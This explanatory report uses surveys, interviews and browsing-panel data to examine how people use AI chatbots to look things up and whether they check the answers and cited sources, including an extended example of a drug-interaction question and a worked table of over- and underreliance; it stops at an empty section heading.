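# Starting with a chatbot: how people look for information with AI, and whether they check and control what they take from it

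## What it means to start with a chatbot and keep editorial control

A chatbot is a conversational program built on a large language model, which is software that has learned from a huge amount of text to continue a piece of writing a few letters at a time. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT, and others include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People use chatbots to draft letters, write computer code and, increasingly, look things up. For about twenty-five years, looking something up online meant typing a few words into a search engine, scanning a list of links and reading a page or two. A person who starts with a chatbot gets a written answer immediately and sees the sources afterwards, if at all.

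Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses the term "AI search" for any system that retrieves web pages and has a language model write an answer from them. Google also now opens many of its results pages with an AI Overview, a short summary written by a language model. Someone who meant to use a search engine may therefore start with an AI answer.

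The most prominent recent estimate of how much people search with ChatGPT comes from Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer work on the product. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes him as saying in November 2026 that ChatGPT's "search-like queries" had reached roughly one-fifth of Google's volume. Each question that triggers a web search counts separately, even within one conversation. Shi and colleagues note that questions ChatGPT answers without searching, such as a request to define a word, do not count. OpenAI gave no source, period or region for the Google figure, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, which also cites an older estimate of about 12 percent from the marketing-software company Ahrefs. The one-fifth figure is best read as an order of magnitude, and because it excludes questions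 answered without a search, it is a poor count of how often people start with a chatbot.

European regulators have begun to treat ChatGPT as a search engine. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT was now a "very large online search engine", a class with the strictest duties under the EU's law on online services. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page reports about 185.6 million for ChatGPT search, averaged over the six months to 30 September 2026. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks the service poses, including those to elections, public security and users' health.

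The European Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it converses and also searches the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that Article 3(j) of the Digital Services Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. The designation therefore covers ChatGPT's search function but not its conversational one, according to Stan (2026) in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*. Users get both in the same window, often in the same conversation.

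### One question by two routes

Suppose a woman who takes sertraline, an antidepressant, has hurt her back and wants to know whether she can take ibuprofen with it. Taking both raises the risk of bleeding, mainly in the stomach and gut. How much this matters for her depends on her age, the dose of ibuprofen, how many days she takes it and whether she has ever had an ulcer.

With a search engine she types the two names and gets a ranked list. Google's ranking has already narrowed her choice, since few people look far below the top results, but the rest is up to her. She might see a page from a national health service, the manufacturer's leaflet, a commercial interaction checker and a forum thread in which people report taking both for years. She knows who published each page before she opens it. If she opens two or three, she may read on one that patients should ask a doctor first, and on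 another, meant for doctors, that the two can be taken together with another drug to protect the stomach. She then has to make sense of the difference herself. She may do all this badly, by reading only the top result or by settling on the forum because it gives the answer she wanted.

With a chatbot she types the question as a sentence, and software takes over several of these steps, including deciding whether to search and what to search for. Fry told his interviewer that ChatGPT runs a web search for health and finance questions, among others, because people want current facts. Williams-Cook (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Secretly Googling Things*, describes how ChatGPT and Gemini run ordinary searches in the background, and how the results determine whose pages appear in the answer. Search marketers call this step "fan-out" because one question becomes several queries. Mohanadasan (2026), in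 *ChatGPT Rebuilt Its Search Tool, I Read The New Language It Speaks*, examined the queries behind eight questions and found that OpenAI had replaced their whole format within four days.

The chatbot then selects pages and passages within them, and finally words the answer. The woman might read that occasional use is "usually fine for healthy adults" but that the combination "can increase the risk of bleeding", so she should check with a pharmacist. This is reasonable, but it combines a leaflet's advice to ask first with a clinical page's advice that the combination is acceptable with a protective drug, without showing that the two sources differ. The answer leaves out the protective drug. It may also leave out the line about ulcers, in which she might have recognised herself.

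The chatbot has advantages over a list of links. She can add that she had an ulcer in 2019 and get an answer that takes it into account, and a good system may ask about ulcers before she thinks to mention one. But Biswas and Lin (2026) observe in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* that web search exposes documents that a user can compare, whereas a chatbot often presents its synthesis before its sources. On a results page she has to choose a source to get any answer, but with a chatbot she already has the answer, so looking at a source is extra work.

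### Where the answer and its citations come from

How much a citation is worth depends on how the system produced the answer, and there are broadly three ways.

A chatbot can answer from the model's training alone. During training, the developer adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts text well. Facts that recur in the training text affect those parameters, but the parameters don't record which page a fact came from. The warning about sertraline and ibuprofen is old and often repeated, so a model will probably reproduce it correctly. A warning that a regulator issued last month will be missing. ChatGPT once produced all its answers this way; Fry recalls in *ChatGPT Comes For Google's Lunch Money With 20% Search Volume Claim* (Velasco, 2026) that it "didn't have any up-to-date information". OpenAI introduced web search for paying subscribers on 31 October 2024 and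 extended it to people without accounts on 5 February 2025.

The model generates the author, title and year of a citation in an answer of this kind the same way it generates the rest of the text. The result may be a real work, a real work with the wrong date, or a work that doesn't exist. Biswas and Lin recall the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a document containing judicial decisions that an AI system had invented, and a federal court sanctioned them.

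With web retrieval, the software sends queries to a search index, fetches some of the pages and adds passages from them to the model's input with the user's question. The model writes its answer from that combined input. Each citation links to a page that the system retrieved, so the page nearly always exists and the user can open it. Citation support means that the page also backs the claim beside the link. It can fail because the model misstated the passage, or because the sentence came from training and the link only appears near it. A paragraph can mix retrieved material with material from training without showing the reader which is which. Audits of AI search have repeatedly found citations that do not support their claims.

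A research agent, which OpenAI, Google and other companies sell under names like "deep research", repeats the cycle many times. It plans, searches, reads, and uses what it has read to write further queries. After some minutes it delivers a report that may draw on dozens or hundreds of pages. Early choices matter more here because a page the agent reads in the first minute can shape every later search. Each citation points to one of the pages the agent opened, but some sentences summarise five or six pages, so no single link could fully support them. The report may also leave out the pages the agent read and set aside, which are often the ones a careful reader would most want to know about.

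Chatbots also attribute claims more loosely, citing "official guidance" or "experts" without linking to a source. Biswas and Lin call such phrases verification signifiers, which suggest that evidence exists but give the user nothing to inspect. They call a link material support. A user who sees only the phrase can ask the chatbot where the claim comes from, but the system that generated the claim also generates the reply. Unless it runs a new search, the reply comes from the same parameters as the original answer.

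### Editorial control as four decisions

"Editorial control" comes from publishing, where it means the power to decide what a newspaper, book or programme contains. An editor need not do the reporting, but she assigns the story, decides which sources to trust, cuts claims the reporter cannot support, and decides whether to publish the piece. For a chatbot user, editorial control covers four decisions that the user can keep or give up: what to ask, which sources to trust, which claims to accept, and what to use or pass on.

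The woman with the sore back decides what question to ask when she describes her own case, including her ulcer, and notices that the chatbot has answered a slightly different question about "healthy adults". She decides which sources to rely on when she asks for the manufacturer's leaflet and discounts the forum. She needs to judge each claim in the answer separately, because she may accept that the risk exists but doubt that it is small. She then decides how to use the answer when she takes the tablet, phones the pharmacist, or forwards the answer to her sister, who takes a different antidepressant.

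By this definition, a person can delegate a great deal of work and still keep control. Opening a source is evidence of control but doesn't guarantee it. Someone who tells a research agent to use only regulators' documents, reads the report critically, and opens the two links her decision depends on has kept more control than someone who clicks idly through ten search results.

The four-part division is a working definition with no standard scale, and studies measure only parts of it. Browsing records, such as those Shi and colleagues analysed, show which websites people visited, and so help to show how they chose sources, but don't include what they asked. Conversation records include the text but not the website visits. Biswas and Lin, who used such records, class a user as "accepting" when the next message continues without any visible check or challenge. That class would include someone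 who opened three sources in another tab, found that they agreed and went on with the conversation. Surveys can ask about all four decisions but depend on people's memory and honesty. The decision with the largest consequences, what to do with an answer, is the hardest to observe because it mostly happens away from the screen.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Researchers who study how people work with machines distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice to act on or accept what the machine provides. Either can exist without the other. A student with an essay due in an hour may rely on a chatbot she does not trust, and a doctor who trusts one may still look up the dose because the hospital requires it. People who report low trust in a survey may therefore still rely on a chatbot's answers.

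We can judge a user's reliance on a chatbot only if we know whether its answers were right. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. If a chatbot gets 80 of a user's 100 questions right, and she accepts 76 of the right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones, she has overrelied on it 15 times and underrelied on it 4 times.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
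|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 76 (sound reliance) | 4 (underreliance) | 80 |
| Answer is wrong | 15 (overreliance) | 5 (sound rejection) | 20 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

Her overreliance rate is 15 out of 20, or 75 percent. Her underreliance rate is 4 out of 80, or 5 percent. Each rate has its own denominator, and neither follows from the fact that she accepted 91 answers out of 100. If *p* is the share of answers that are right, *u* the underreliance rate and *o* the overreliance rate, the share she accepts is

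*p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)*o* = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.91.

Even an observer who knows *p* can't work out both the overreliance and underreliance rates from the number of answers a user accepts. Another user could accept 91 answers by taking all 80 right ones and 11 wrong ones, for an overreliance rate of 55 percent and no underreliance. A third could accept all 20 wrong answers and only 71 right ones, for an overreliance rate of 100 percent and an underreliance rate of about 11 percent. All three users look the same in a record that only counts acceptances. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know which answers were wrong, so the cleanest measurements come from experiments that plant the errors.

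In the table, the user handled 81 answers correctly, accepting 76 that were right and rejecting 5 that were wrong. That is only one more than the 80 she would have handled correctly by accepting everything, because she also rejected four good answers. Whether her scepticism was worthwhile depends on the stakes, since avoiding five dangerous drug combinations matters far more than losing four restaurant tips.

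The two rates describe the user, but the number of errors she accepts also depends on the chatbot. If the system improved to 98 right answers in 100 and her habits stayed the same, her overreliance rate would still be 75 percent, but she would accept one or two wrong answers instead of 15. Real answers also fit the table less neatly than the example does, because a single reply may contain ten claims of which nine are right, and a user may accept some, reject others and leave the rest undecided.

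Calibrated reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, and focusing checks where an error is likely or would be harmful. Nobody can check everything, so the choice of what to check matters. If the user in the example verified 20 of her 100 answers at random, she could expect to find four of the 20 errors. She would find more if she could tell which answers were doubtful, and she would avoid more harm by starting with the answer about sertraline and ibuprofen and skipping the one about a film's release date.

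## What people say in surveys and interviews about using and checking chatbots

About half of American adults say they use chatbots, and most of those users look things up with them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,119 adults that the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, ran from 17 to 23 February 2026. Pew asked people whether they "ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and 49 percent said yes. About a quarter of all adults said they used one daily. In August 2024, 33 percent had told Pew that they had ever used a chatbot. That earlier figure includes people who had tried one but no longer used it, so use has probably grown by more than the two figures suggest.

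Pew then gave the users a list and asked, "Do you ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?"

| Use | Share of chatbot users | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| To search for information | 86% | 42% |
| To get medical advice | 42% | 20% |
| To get diet and fitness information | 40% | 20% |
| To get news | 27% | 13% |
| For emotional support or advice | 20% | 10% |
| For companionship | 8% | 4% |

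The 42 percent is a high estimate of how many people habitually start with a chatbot, because it includes anyone who has "ever" used one to "search for information", which could mean checking a spelling or comparing mortgages. Questions about where people go first give much lower figures. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reports a Pew poll in which 1 percent of American adults said they turn first to a chatbot for breaking news, compared with 28 percent for search engines and 36 percent for a preferred news organisation. On health, *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* cites an earlier survey of 2,002 American adults, about a third of whom had put health questions to a language model. Of those, 14 percent went to the model first and 62 percent still usually began with a search engine.

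Many people also read AI answers in search engines. In February, 60 percent told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10 percent were not sure whether they did. People can only report what they notice. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that by December, 77 percent came across such summaries at least sometimes.

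### News

Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 15 percent of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in late August 2026, up from 9 percent a year earlier. Three percent did so often, 12 percent sometimes, 20 percent rarely and 65 percent never. In total, 35 percent got news this way at least rarely, but in February only 13 percent had said yes when asked whether they ever did. Six months of growth cannot plausibly explain the difference. People who seldom do something seem to answer "no" to a yes-or-no question but "rarely" when that is an option, and this problem also affects questions about checking.

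The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 percent in a year across the dozens of countries in the institute's annual survey of news audiences. Only 1 percent call AI their main source of news. Use is higher among the youngest adults than the oldest (17 against 5 percent), and higher among the heaviest news consumers than among people who look at the news once a day (18 against 7 percent). So the people who get news from chatbots are mostly people who already know a good deal about current events and have other sources to compare an answer with.

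Among chatbot users, 44 percent trust news from chatbots, compared with 17 percent of non-users. A survey taken at one point in time can't show whether people use chatbots because they trust them or come to trust them through use.

In a Reuters Institute survey across 45 markets, the most common way of using chatbots for news was to ask follow-up questions, which 42 percent of those who use them for news said they do. About a third ask for the latest news, about a third ask for summaries, and about a third ask how reliable a news source is. People who ask about reliability are checking the source, but they rely on the chatbot to judge it.

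### Health

Two surveys in 2026 found that about a third of American adults use AI for health questions. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34 percent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March and found that 32 percent had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, 29 percent about physical health and 16 percent about mental health. Pew's February figure of 20 percent is lower, probably because it asked about "medical advice", and a person who asks what a cholesterol reading means may not think of the reply as advice.

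Many of these uses bear on a decision. A quarter of adults told Pew that they use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and 15 percent said they use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. Speed is the most common reason in both surveys. Money and access also matter, especially for young people. Among users under 30, 38 percent told KFF that a major reason was having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. The usual advice to check with a doctor is of limited help to them.

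Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47 percent of people who ask chatbots about health call the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48 percent call it somewhat helpful. But these ratings are weak evidence about accuracy, because a wrong answer that settles a worry feels as helpful as a right one.

### Elections and personal decisions

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 percent of 5,273 U.S. adults surveyed from 12 to 18 October were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections. According to the local news article *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76 percent of the 427 people in that group looked for candidates' positions, and 71 percent checked the accuracy of things they had heard or read elsewhere. Forty percent, or about 3 percent of all adults,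 wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. Because the group is small, its margin of error is 5.7 percentage points.

Polls about plans and attitudes gave higher numbers than Pew's. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, published by the newsletter caucusai in May 2026, reported that 15 percent of 1,892 registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. In March, the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 adults how comfortable they would be using a chatbot "to help you decide which candidate to vote for", and 37 percent said they would be very or somewhat comfortable (*Views on AI in elections*). The numbers are not strictly comparable with Pew's because the questions and populations differ. People can also say they would be comfortable using a chatbot this way without ever doing it.

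Checking claims was also a leading use of chatbots in Verasight's poll, where 24 percent of adults said they use them to fact-check something they saw online or heard from someone. People probably still use search engines more than chatbots for this. Reed (2026) found in *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* that seven in ten American adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to learn more about a story or to check whether it is true.

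There is less evidence about other personal decisions. One in ten adults told Pew that they use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, asked 1,000 American chatbot users how important it would be to know when a chatbot was not confident in its answer. 79 percent rated this important for health or medical advice, 77 percent for legal matters and 72 percent for financial decisions. Only 58 percent did for relationship and family advice, about the same as for recipes and trip planning. A question about leaving a marriage can matter as much as one about a medicine, but there is no leaflet to check the answer against, and people may not think of such advice as accurate or inaccurate.

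### How much checking people report

The share of people who say they check depends heavily on the question, and a few much-quoted figures are easy to misread.

Reuters Institute asked people in 27 markets who use chatbots for news how often they click through to the original news sources. As a share of all respondents, including those who never use chatbots for news, 4 percent say they always or often click through from chatbots, compared with 19 percent from search engines and 17 percent from social media. Most of the gap arises because only 9 percent of respondents in those markets use chatbots for news. Dividing 4 by 9 gives about 44 percent of users who say they always or often click through, or between 37 and 53 percent allowing for rounding. That is a high rate, but Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember or give the answer that sounds responsible, and browsing records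 show much less clicking.

The survey also asked why people click through. The most common reason on every platform was wanting more detail, given by 51 percent of those who click from chatbots, 59 percent from search and 60 percent from social media. People who click from chatbots were more likely than the others to say that they wanted to verify the news or learn about its source. The Reuters Institute suggests that more of these clicks come from doubt or curiosity. Another possible explanation is that people must click a search result to get the story, because it shows only a headline and a line or two. A chatbot has already given them the story, so those who still click would more often be people who want to check it.

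Warren and colleagues asked about checking in more detail. They surveyed their 1,000 users through the polling company YouGov in May 2025, and admitted only people who used at least one of nine AI systems every month. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes one of the nine. The survey asked how often people "take the following steps to verify the accuracy of a response" and listed seven:

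- looking up more information online
- reviewing the sources the AI provides
- comparing several chatbots
- checking what others have said online
- talking to a friend, colleague or relative
- talking to an expert
- asking the AI for a confidence rating

Warren and colleagues conclude from participants' answers that 94.7 percent verify chatbot responses some of the time. Only 39 people said they never do, and 14 said they always do.

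The survey asked about seven ways of checking, so it was unlikely to class many people as never checking. Someone who once mentioned a chatbot's answer to a colleague could count as a person who verifies. The 14 people classed as always verifying presumably had to answer "always" to every step, including asking an expert about every response, which hardly anyone could honestly say. The ranking of the steps is more informative. The most common were looking things up online, reviewing the AI's sources and seeing what other people say, and the least common were asking the chatbot for a confidence rating and comparing chatbots.

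On a five-point scale of agreement, the same people averaged 3.41 for "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy" and 3.10 for "I assume that AI responses are accurate unless proven otherwise". The average respondent slightly agreed with both, even though the statements are in tension. This may be because some people tend to agree with any survey statement, or because some double-check often in one part of life and hardly at all in another. Lack of time or skill does not seem to be the main obstacle to checking, since the averages for "takes too much time" (2.92) and for being uncertain how to verify (2.70) were just below the midpoint.

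*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a much higher share of people who always check. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people online, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. Leaving out five who had never used a language model, 38 percent said they always verify the answers they get, 51 percent said they do so selectively, and 11 percent said they don't verify at all. The 38 percent is a weak estimate for the general public, because the researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and about a quarter of the participants were students. The survey also showed people an example of an invented answer, and some reacted to it immediately, including one who wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust."

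Some participants said that they always verified outputs, but also that they relied uncritically on the chatbot's summaries. They may not have thought of a summary of a document they supplied as information that needs verifying, even though it can leave out or distort what the document says. Ryser and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy EY in which only 27 percent of people in Germany said they verify AI-generated content.

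At the other extreme is a health survey that people sometimes cite as evidence that hardly anyone checks. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 workers on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Only 63 of them had used chatbots for health information. Of those, 12 said they had cross-checked it and 30 said they had followed the advice, so at least 18 must have followed it without cross-checking.

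Twelve out of 63 is 19 percent, but with so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 30 percent. Yun and Bickmore also found that people followed and cross-checked advice from chatbots less often than advice from search engines, health websites, forums or social media. They interpret the lower rate of following as caution. A person who has decided to ignore an answer has no reason to check it, so the two low rates may have the same cause.

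In KFF's March poll, 58 percent of those who had used AI for physical health advice said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42 percent of those who had used it for mental health advice. These visits were not always a check on what the AI had said, because many users were preparing for an appointment they might have made anyway. Wanting to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider was a major reason for asking AI for 41 percent. Among everyone aged 18 to 29, 21 percent had used AI for physical health advice and then not followed up, about twice the share of older adults.

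A second KFF poll (2026) surveyed 2,480 adults in May. According to its summary, few users of social media and AI take steps to validate health information, but the figures it gives, such as the 36 percent who follow up with a doctor at least most of the time, come from questions about social media only.

People may skip some checks because they are confident in their own judgement. In KFF's May poll, 56 percent of adults were confident that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true, as were 69 percent of those who use AI for health at least monthly. Warren and colleagues found that 95 percent of their participants were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate a chatbot's accuracy. Their scale inflated this figure, because only one of its five options, "not at all confident", was negative.

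People's reports of chatbot errors don't show how well they judge answers either, because they can report only the errors they notice, and someone who accepts every wrong answer will report none. Warren and colleagues found that 81 percent said they had received false or inaccurate answers in the previous 30 days, most of them "rarely" or "sometimes". Haner reports that 57 percent of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

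### What prompts a check

Interviews are better suited to explaining these answers, particularly when the researcher watches the person at work. In a think-aloud study, participants share their screens and describe what they are doing and why. For *Action, Ease & Personalization*, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, held 53 such interviews in the United States and India in October 2025. All the participants used chatbots at least weekly and followed current events at least somewhat closely. CNTI chose them for variety, so it does not report what share of people behave in a given way. Interviews can show the motives, intentions and beliefs behind a habit, but not how common the habit is. Being watched may also make people more careful than usual.

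CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* describes interviewees who compared chatbot answers about legal procedures or rights with government or law-firm websites because a mistake would have serious consequences. Others checked only when an answer felt wrong, because it conflicted with what they already believed or seemed biased. One person in India looked at whether ChatGPT's answers about gold prices "match [their] thinking".

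Ryser and colleagues' respondents gave similar accounts, which come close to calibrated reliance. One would trust an answer completely if it was "ok to be wrong" but only 70 to 80 percent if it had to be correct. Another was more likely to verify an answer when an error would have a large impact, when they did not know enough to judge the answer, and when it seemed illogical.

Interviewees constantly mention high stakes, but only 39 percent of Warren and colleagues' survey respondents chose an important or high-stakes subject as a reason for double-checking. More chose making sure of accuracy for their own information (59 percent) or before sharing it with others (52 percent). The gap does not show that stakes matter less than interviewees suggest, because "I want to ensure accuracy for my own information" is general enough for almost anyone to tick. The 52 percent figure suggests that many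 users check late, when they are about to put their own name to a claim.

CNTI disagrees with Ryser and colleagues about gut feeling. CNTI sees confirmation bias in people who check only what surprises them. Ryser and colleagues recommend that users rely on intuition when they can't verify an answer, although they warn that it can produce unwarranted confidence. Intuition probably helps users catch answers that are garbled or contradict themselves. It is a poor guide to fluent, plausible errors, the kind language models are best known for, and no help with errors that agree with what the user already thinks. For example, if the woman taking sertraline has already taken ibuprofen for a week without trouble, "usually fine" will match her experience, and she will see nothing to check.

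The errors that CNTI's interviewees did catch fit this account. One noticed that a chatbot had supplied last year's American football schedule. Another saw that every linked article dated from early 2024, and a third noticed that the articles about a fast-moving story were a month old. All three already knew the subject well, which suggests that gut feeling works best for people who have the least need for a chatbot.

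Well over half of CNTI's interviewees remembered getting inaccurate information from a chatbot at least once, though few could describe a specific case. None had stopped using chatbots because of it; they corrected the chatbot and carried on. They were much harsher about errors and bias in the news media. CNTI suggests that conversing with a chatbot makes people forgiving because they can ask again, which they can't do with a printed article.

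### What people count as checking

Survey respondents who are asked whether they "verify" an answer decide for themselves what the word means. The most common method CNTI saw was asking a second chatbot the same question. Other people compared the answer with search results or social media, or asked someone they trusted. A few followed the links and compared the pages with the answer. Some told the chatbot to use only "verified" or "evidence-based" references, and some asked it to recommend good sources and then went to those directly.

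These methods differ greatly in what they can reveal. A second chatbot may catch a random slip, but the two models have learned from much of the same text and may retrieve the same pages, so they can share a mistake. Telling a chatbot to use verified references may improve the answer but does not check it, because the user still assumes that the answer matches its references. The user has exercised editorial control over which sources count, but has not decided whether to accept each claim. A user who also reads the sources keeps control of both decisions.

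Comparing chatbots was among the least common checking steps in Warren and colleagues' survey, but CNTI found it the most common. Both findings may be accurate for the people studied. CNTI recruited regular users, some of whom already switched between free chatbots to get around usage limits, so a second opinion was easy to get. In early 2025, Yun and Bickmore found that only 5 of 214 people who used search engines and health websites cross-checked what they had found with an AI tool.

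Some people also believe the chatbot has done the checking for them. Before their survey, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight American users aged 16 to 29 about designs for confidence indicators, which they later tested in an experiment. The interviewees disagreed about what a confidence percentage would mean. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer ("you double-checked, you verified"), so she would not need to. She might still say in a survey that she pays close attention to accuracy.

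### Why the presence of links reassures

Most of CNTI's interviewees took linked sources as a sign that an answer was accurate, and few opened them every time. They typically expanded the source list or hovered over the links to see which websites appeared, then judged the answer by the reputation of those sites. An Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library", and an American said there was no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

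Glancing at the list of sources can expose a chatbot that relies on a shop or an obscure blog, but it doesn't show whether the sources support the answer. Most interviewees took that support for granted. CNTI attributes this assumption partly to how they spoke of chatbots, as "reading" and "understanding" their sources like a person would. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees similarly said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

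If a chatbot user doesn't open a cited link, probably nobody ever will, because the chatbot wrote the answer for that one person. Leaving sources unchecked is more reasonable in other settings, such as reading an encyclopedia. Readers seldom follow its footnotes, but thousands of people read the same article, and one of them may notice a wrong footnote and complain.

Even people who know about the problem do not always check. The interviewee who said that links suggest research had also followed links to fake or non-existent websites. Another said that she clicks on sources, but not when she is "in a rush". Both were describing everyday questions they asked in their own time, so professional researchers make a useful comparison.

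Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers, many of them doctoral students, use chatbots for research tasks they had already planned. Each worked for half an hour while thinking aloud, then answered questions about what they had done. So that participants would not take extra care, Visani Scozzi and colleagues told them only that the study was about information-seeking, and revealed their interest in verification afterwards. The behaviour they saw was therefore more natural than answers to a survey about errors, but 16 people are too few to show how often researchers check.

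These participants knew how to assess a source, but the chatbots made it hard to apply that skill. ChatGPT sometimes gave no references, sometimes only links, and sometimes a list at the end. Both ChatGPT and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, listed some sources without citing them beside any particular statement, so a reader could not tell what those sources had contributed. Answers also did not always accurately reflect the sources they cited. None of the Gemini users tried its double-check function, which compares its statements with search results.

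Warren and colleagues' interviewees asked for a simpler design that shows a short excerpt from the source in the conversation, next to the claim it supports. One liked such a design because "it's saying exactly which part was taken from the source". Users could then compare the claim with the evidence without leaving the page, but they would still rely on the system to choose the right passage.

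## What browsing records show about visits to sources

On American desktop computers, about one ChatGPT session in twenty leads to a recorded visit to an outside website, compared with nearly one Google query in three. Shi and colleagues calculated these rates from browsing records for October 2024 to July 2025. Such records avoid the weaknesses of survey answers, but they miss whatever the tracking software doesn't collect.

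### How a browsing panel works

A clickstream panel is a group of people who let a company or research team log their web browsing. Shi and colleagues used one run by the measurement company Comscore, with roughly 170,000 to 240,000 active households a month. The panel's software logs the requests that a household's computer sends to websites, including the address requested, the time, the file type and often the referrer, which is the address of the page the user came from.

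Suppose the woman who takes sertraline asks ChatGPT about ibuprofen at 9:00 and clicks a link to a health service's page at 9:02. The log will contain a request to ChatGPT at 9:00, with a code that identifies the conversation, and a request for the health service's page at 9:02, with ChatGPT as the referrer. It won't contain her question or the answer. If she had searched Google instead, the log would contain her query, because the query is part of the results page's address, as Padilla, Lam and colleagues note in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (2025).

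A single page can trigger dozens of requests for images and scripts, so Shi and colleagues counted only pages that loaded successfully. They treated repeated loads of one conversation as a single session unless more than an hour passed between them. They counted a visit to an outside page as a referral if its referrer was ChatGPT or Google, and assigned it to the household's most recent conversation or query. They left out sign-in pages, advertising trackers and similar traffic, because logging in to ChatGPT, for example, isn't a visit to a source. A visit with no referrer doesn't count either, which can happen when someone copies the address into a new tab.

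### What follows a ChatGPT session

| | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of use | Session | Query |
| Number recorded | 409,133 | 61,689,308 |
| Share with at least one referral | 5.4% | 31.1% |
| Households using it | 56,578 | 291,747 |
| Households with no referral in ten months | 74.4% | 9.6% |

Comparing ChatGPT sessions with single Google queries understates the gap, because a session can include many questions and so offers more chances to click. When Shi and colleagues counted individual ChatGPT messages instead, which they could do well only for July 2025, a referral followed 1.3 percent of them. When they grouped Google queries into sessions, at least 55 percent of sessions had a referral for every kind of website the household was browsing at the time, compared with about 4 to 12 percent of ChatGPT sessions, depending on the kind of website.

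The household figures are harder to interpret because the average ChatGPT household had about seven sessions in ten months, while the average Google household made more than 200 queries. A household with seven chances to click is much more likely to end up with no clicks than one with 200. The comparison within the same household and week is better evidence, and it found that the share of uses with a referral was 29 percentage points lower for ChatGPT than for Google.

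Shi and colleagues recorded 168,111 referral visits from ChatGPT, but only about 22,000 sessions, or 5.4 percent, included any. That would be nearly eight visits for each of those sessions, which is puzzling when the figure for Google is fewer than two. People may have visited a great many pages in a few of the sessions. Or many visits may have come from conversations that the panel did not count as sessions, since it recorded few conversation codes for people who used ChatGPT without signing in. In that case the 5.4 percent describes mainly signed-in use.

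The monthly rate rose from about 2.6 percent to a peak of 6.7 percent as OpenAI extended web search to more users. The records end before OpenAI changed how ChatGPT displays links in 2026, so the current rate may differ.

ChatGPT also sends people to different kinds of websites than Google does. Compared with Google's referrals, a larger share of ChatGPT's went to reference sites (by 13.1 percentage points), online tools (8.8), academic research (5.4) and sites for software developers (4.7). A smaller share went to social media (by 15.7 points) and ad-supported websites (27.5). The categories are approximate, because a language model assigned them and agreed with a human coder on 79 percent of a sample of sites. Still, people who leave ChatGPT for another site seem more likely than those who leave Google to go somewhere they could look something up.

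People visit sources from ChatGPT most often when they are already doing technical or scholarly work. The referral rate was 13.6 percent when the household's other browsing around the session was mainly on developer sites and 12.9 percent when it was mainly on academic sites. The rate was among the lowest when that browsing was mainly on reference sites, although ChatGPT use was relatively common in that context. These people may already have had a suitable source open.

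Publishers' traffic figures also suggest that chatbots send few visitors. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports data from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for thousands of websites. Page views from ChatGPT more than tripled between December 2024 and December 2025, but chatbots still accounted for less than 1 percent of publishers' page views. Views from Google Search fell by 34 percent over the same period.

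### Clicks on the sources of AI Overviews

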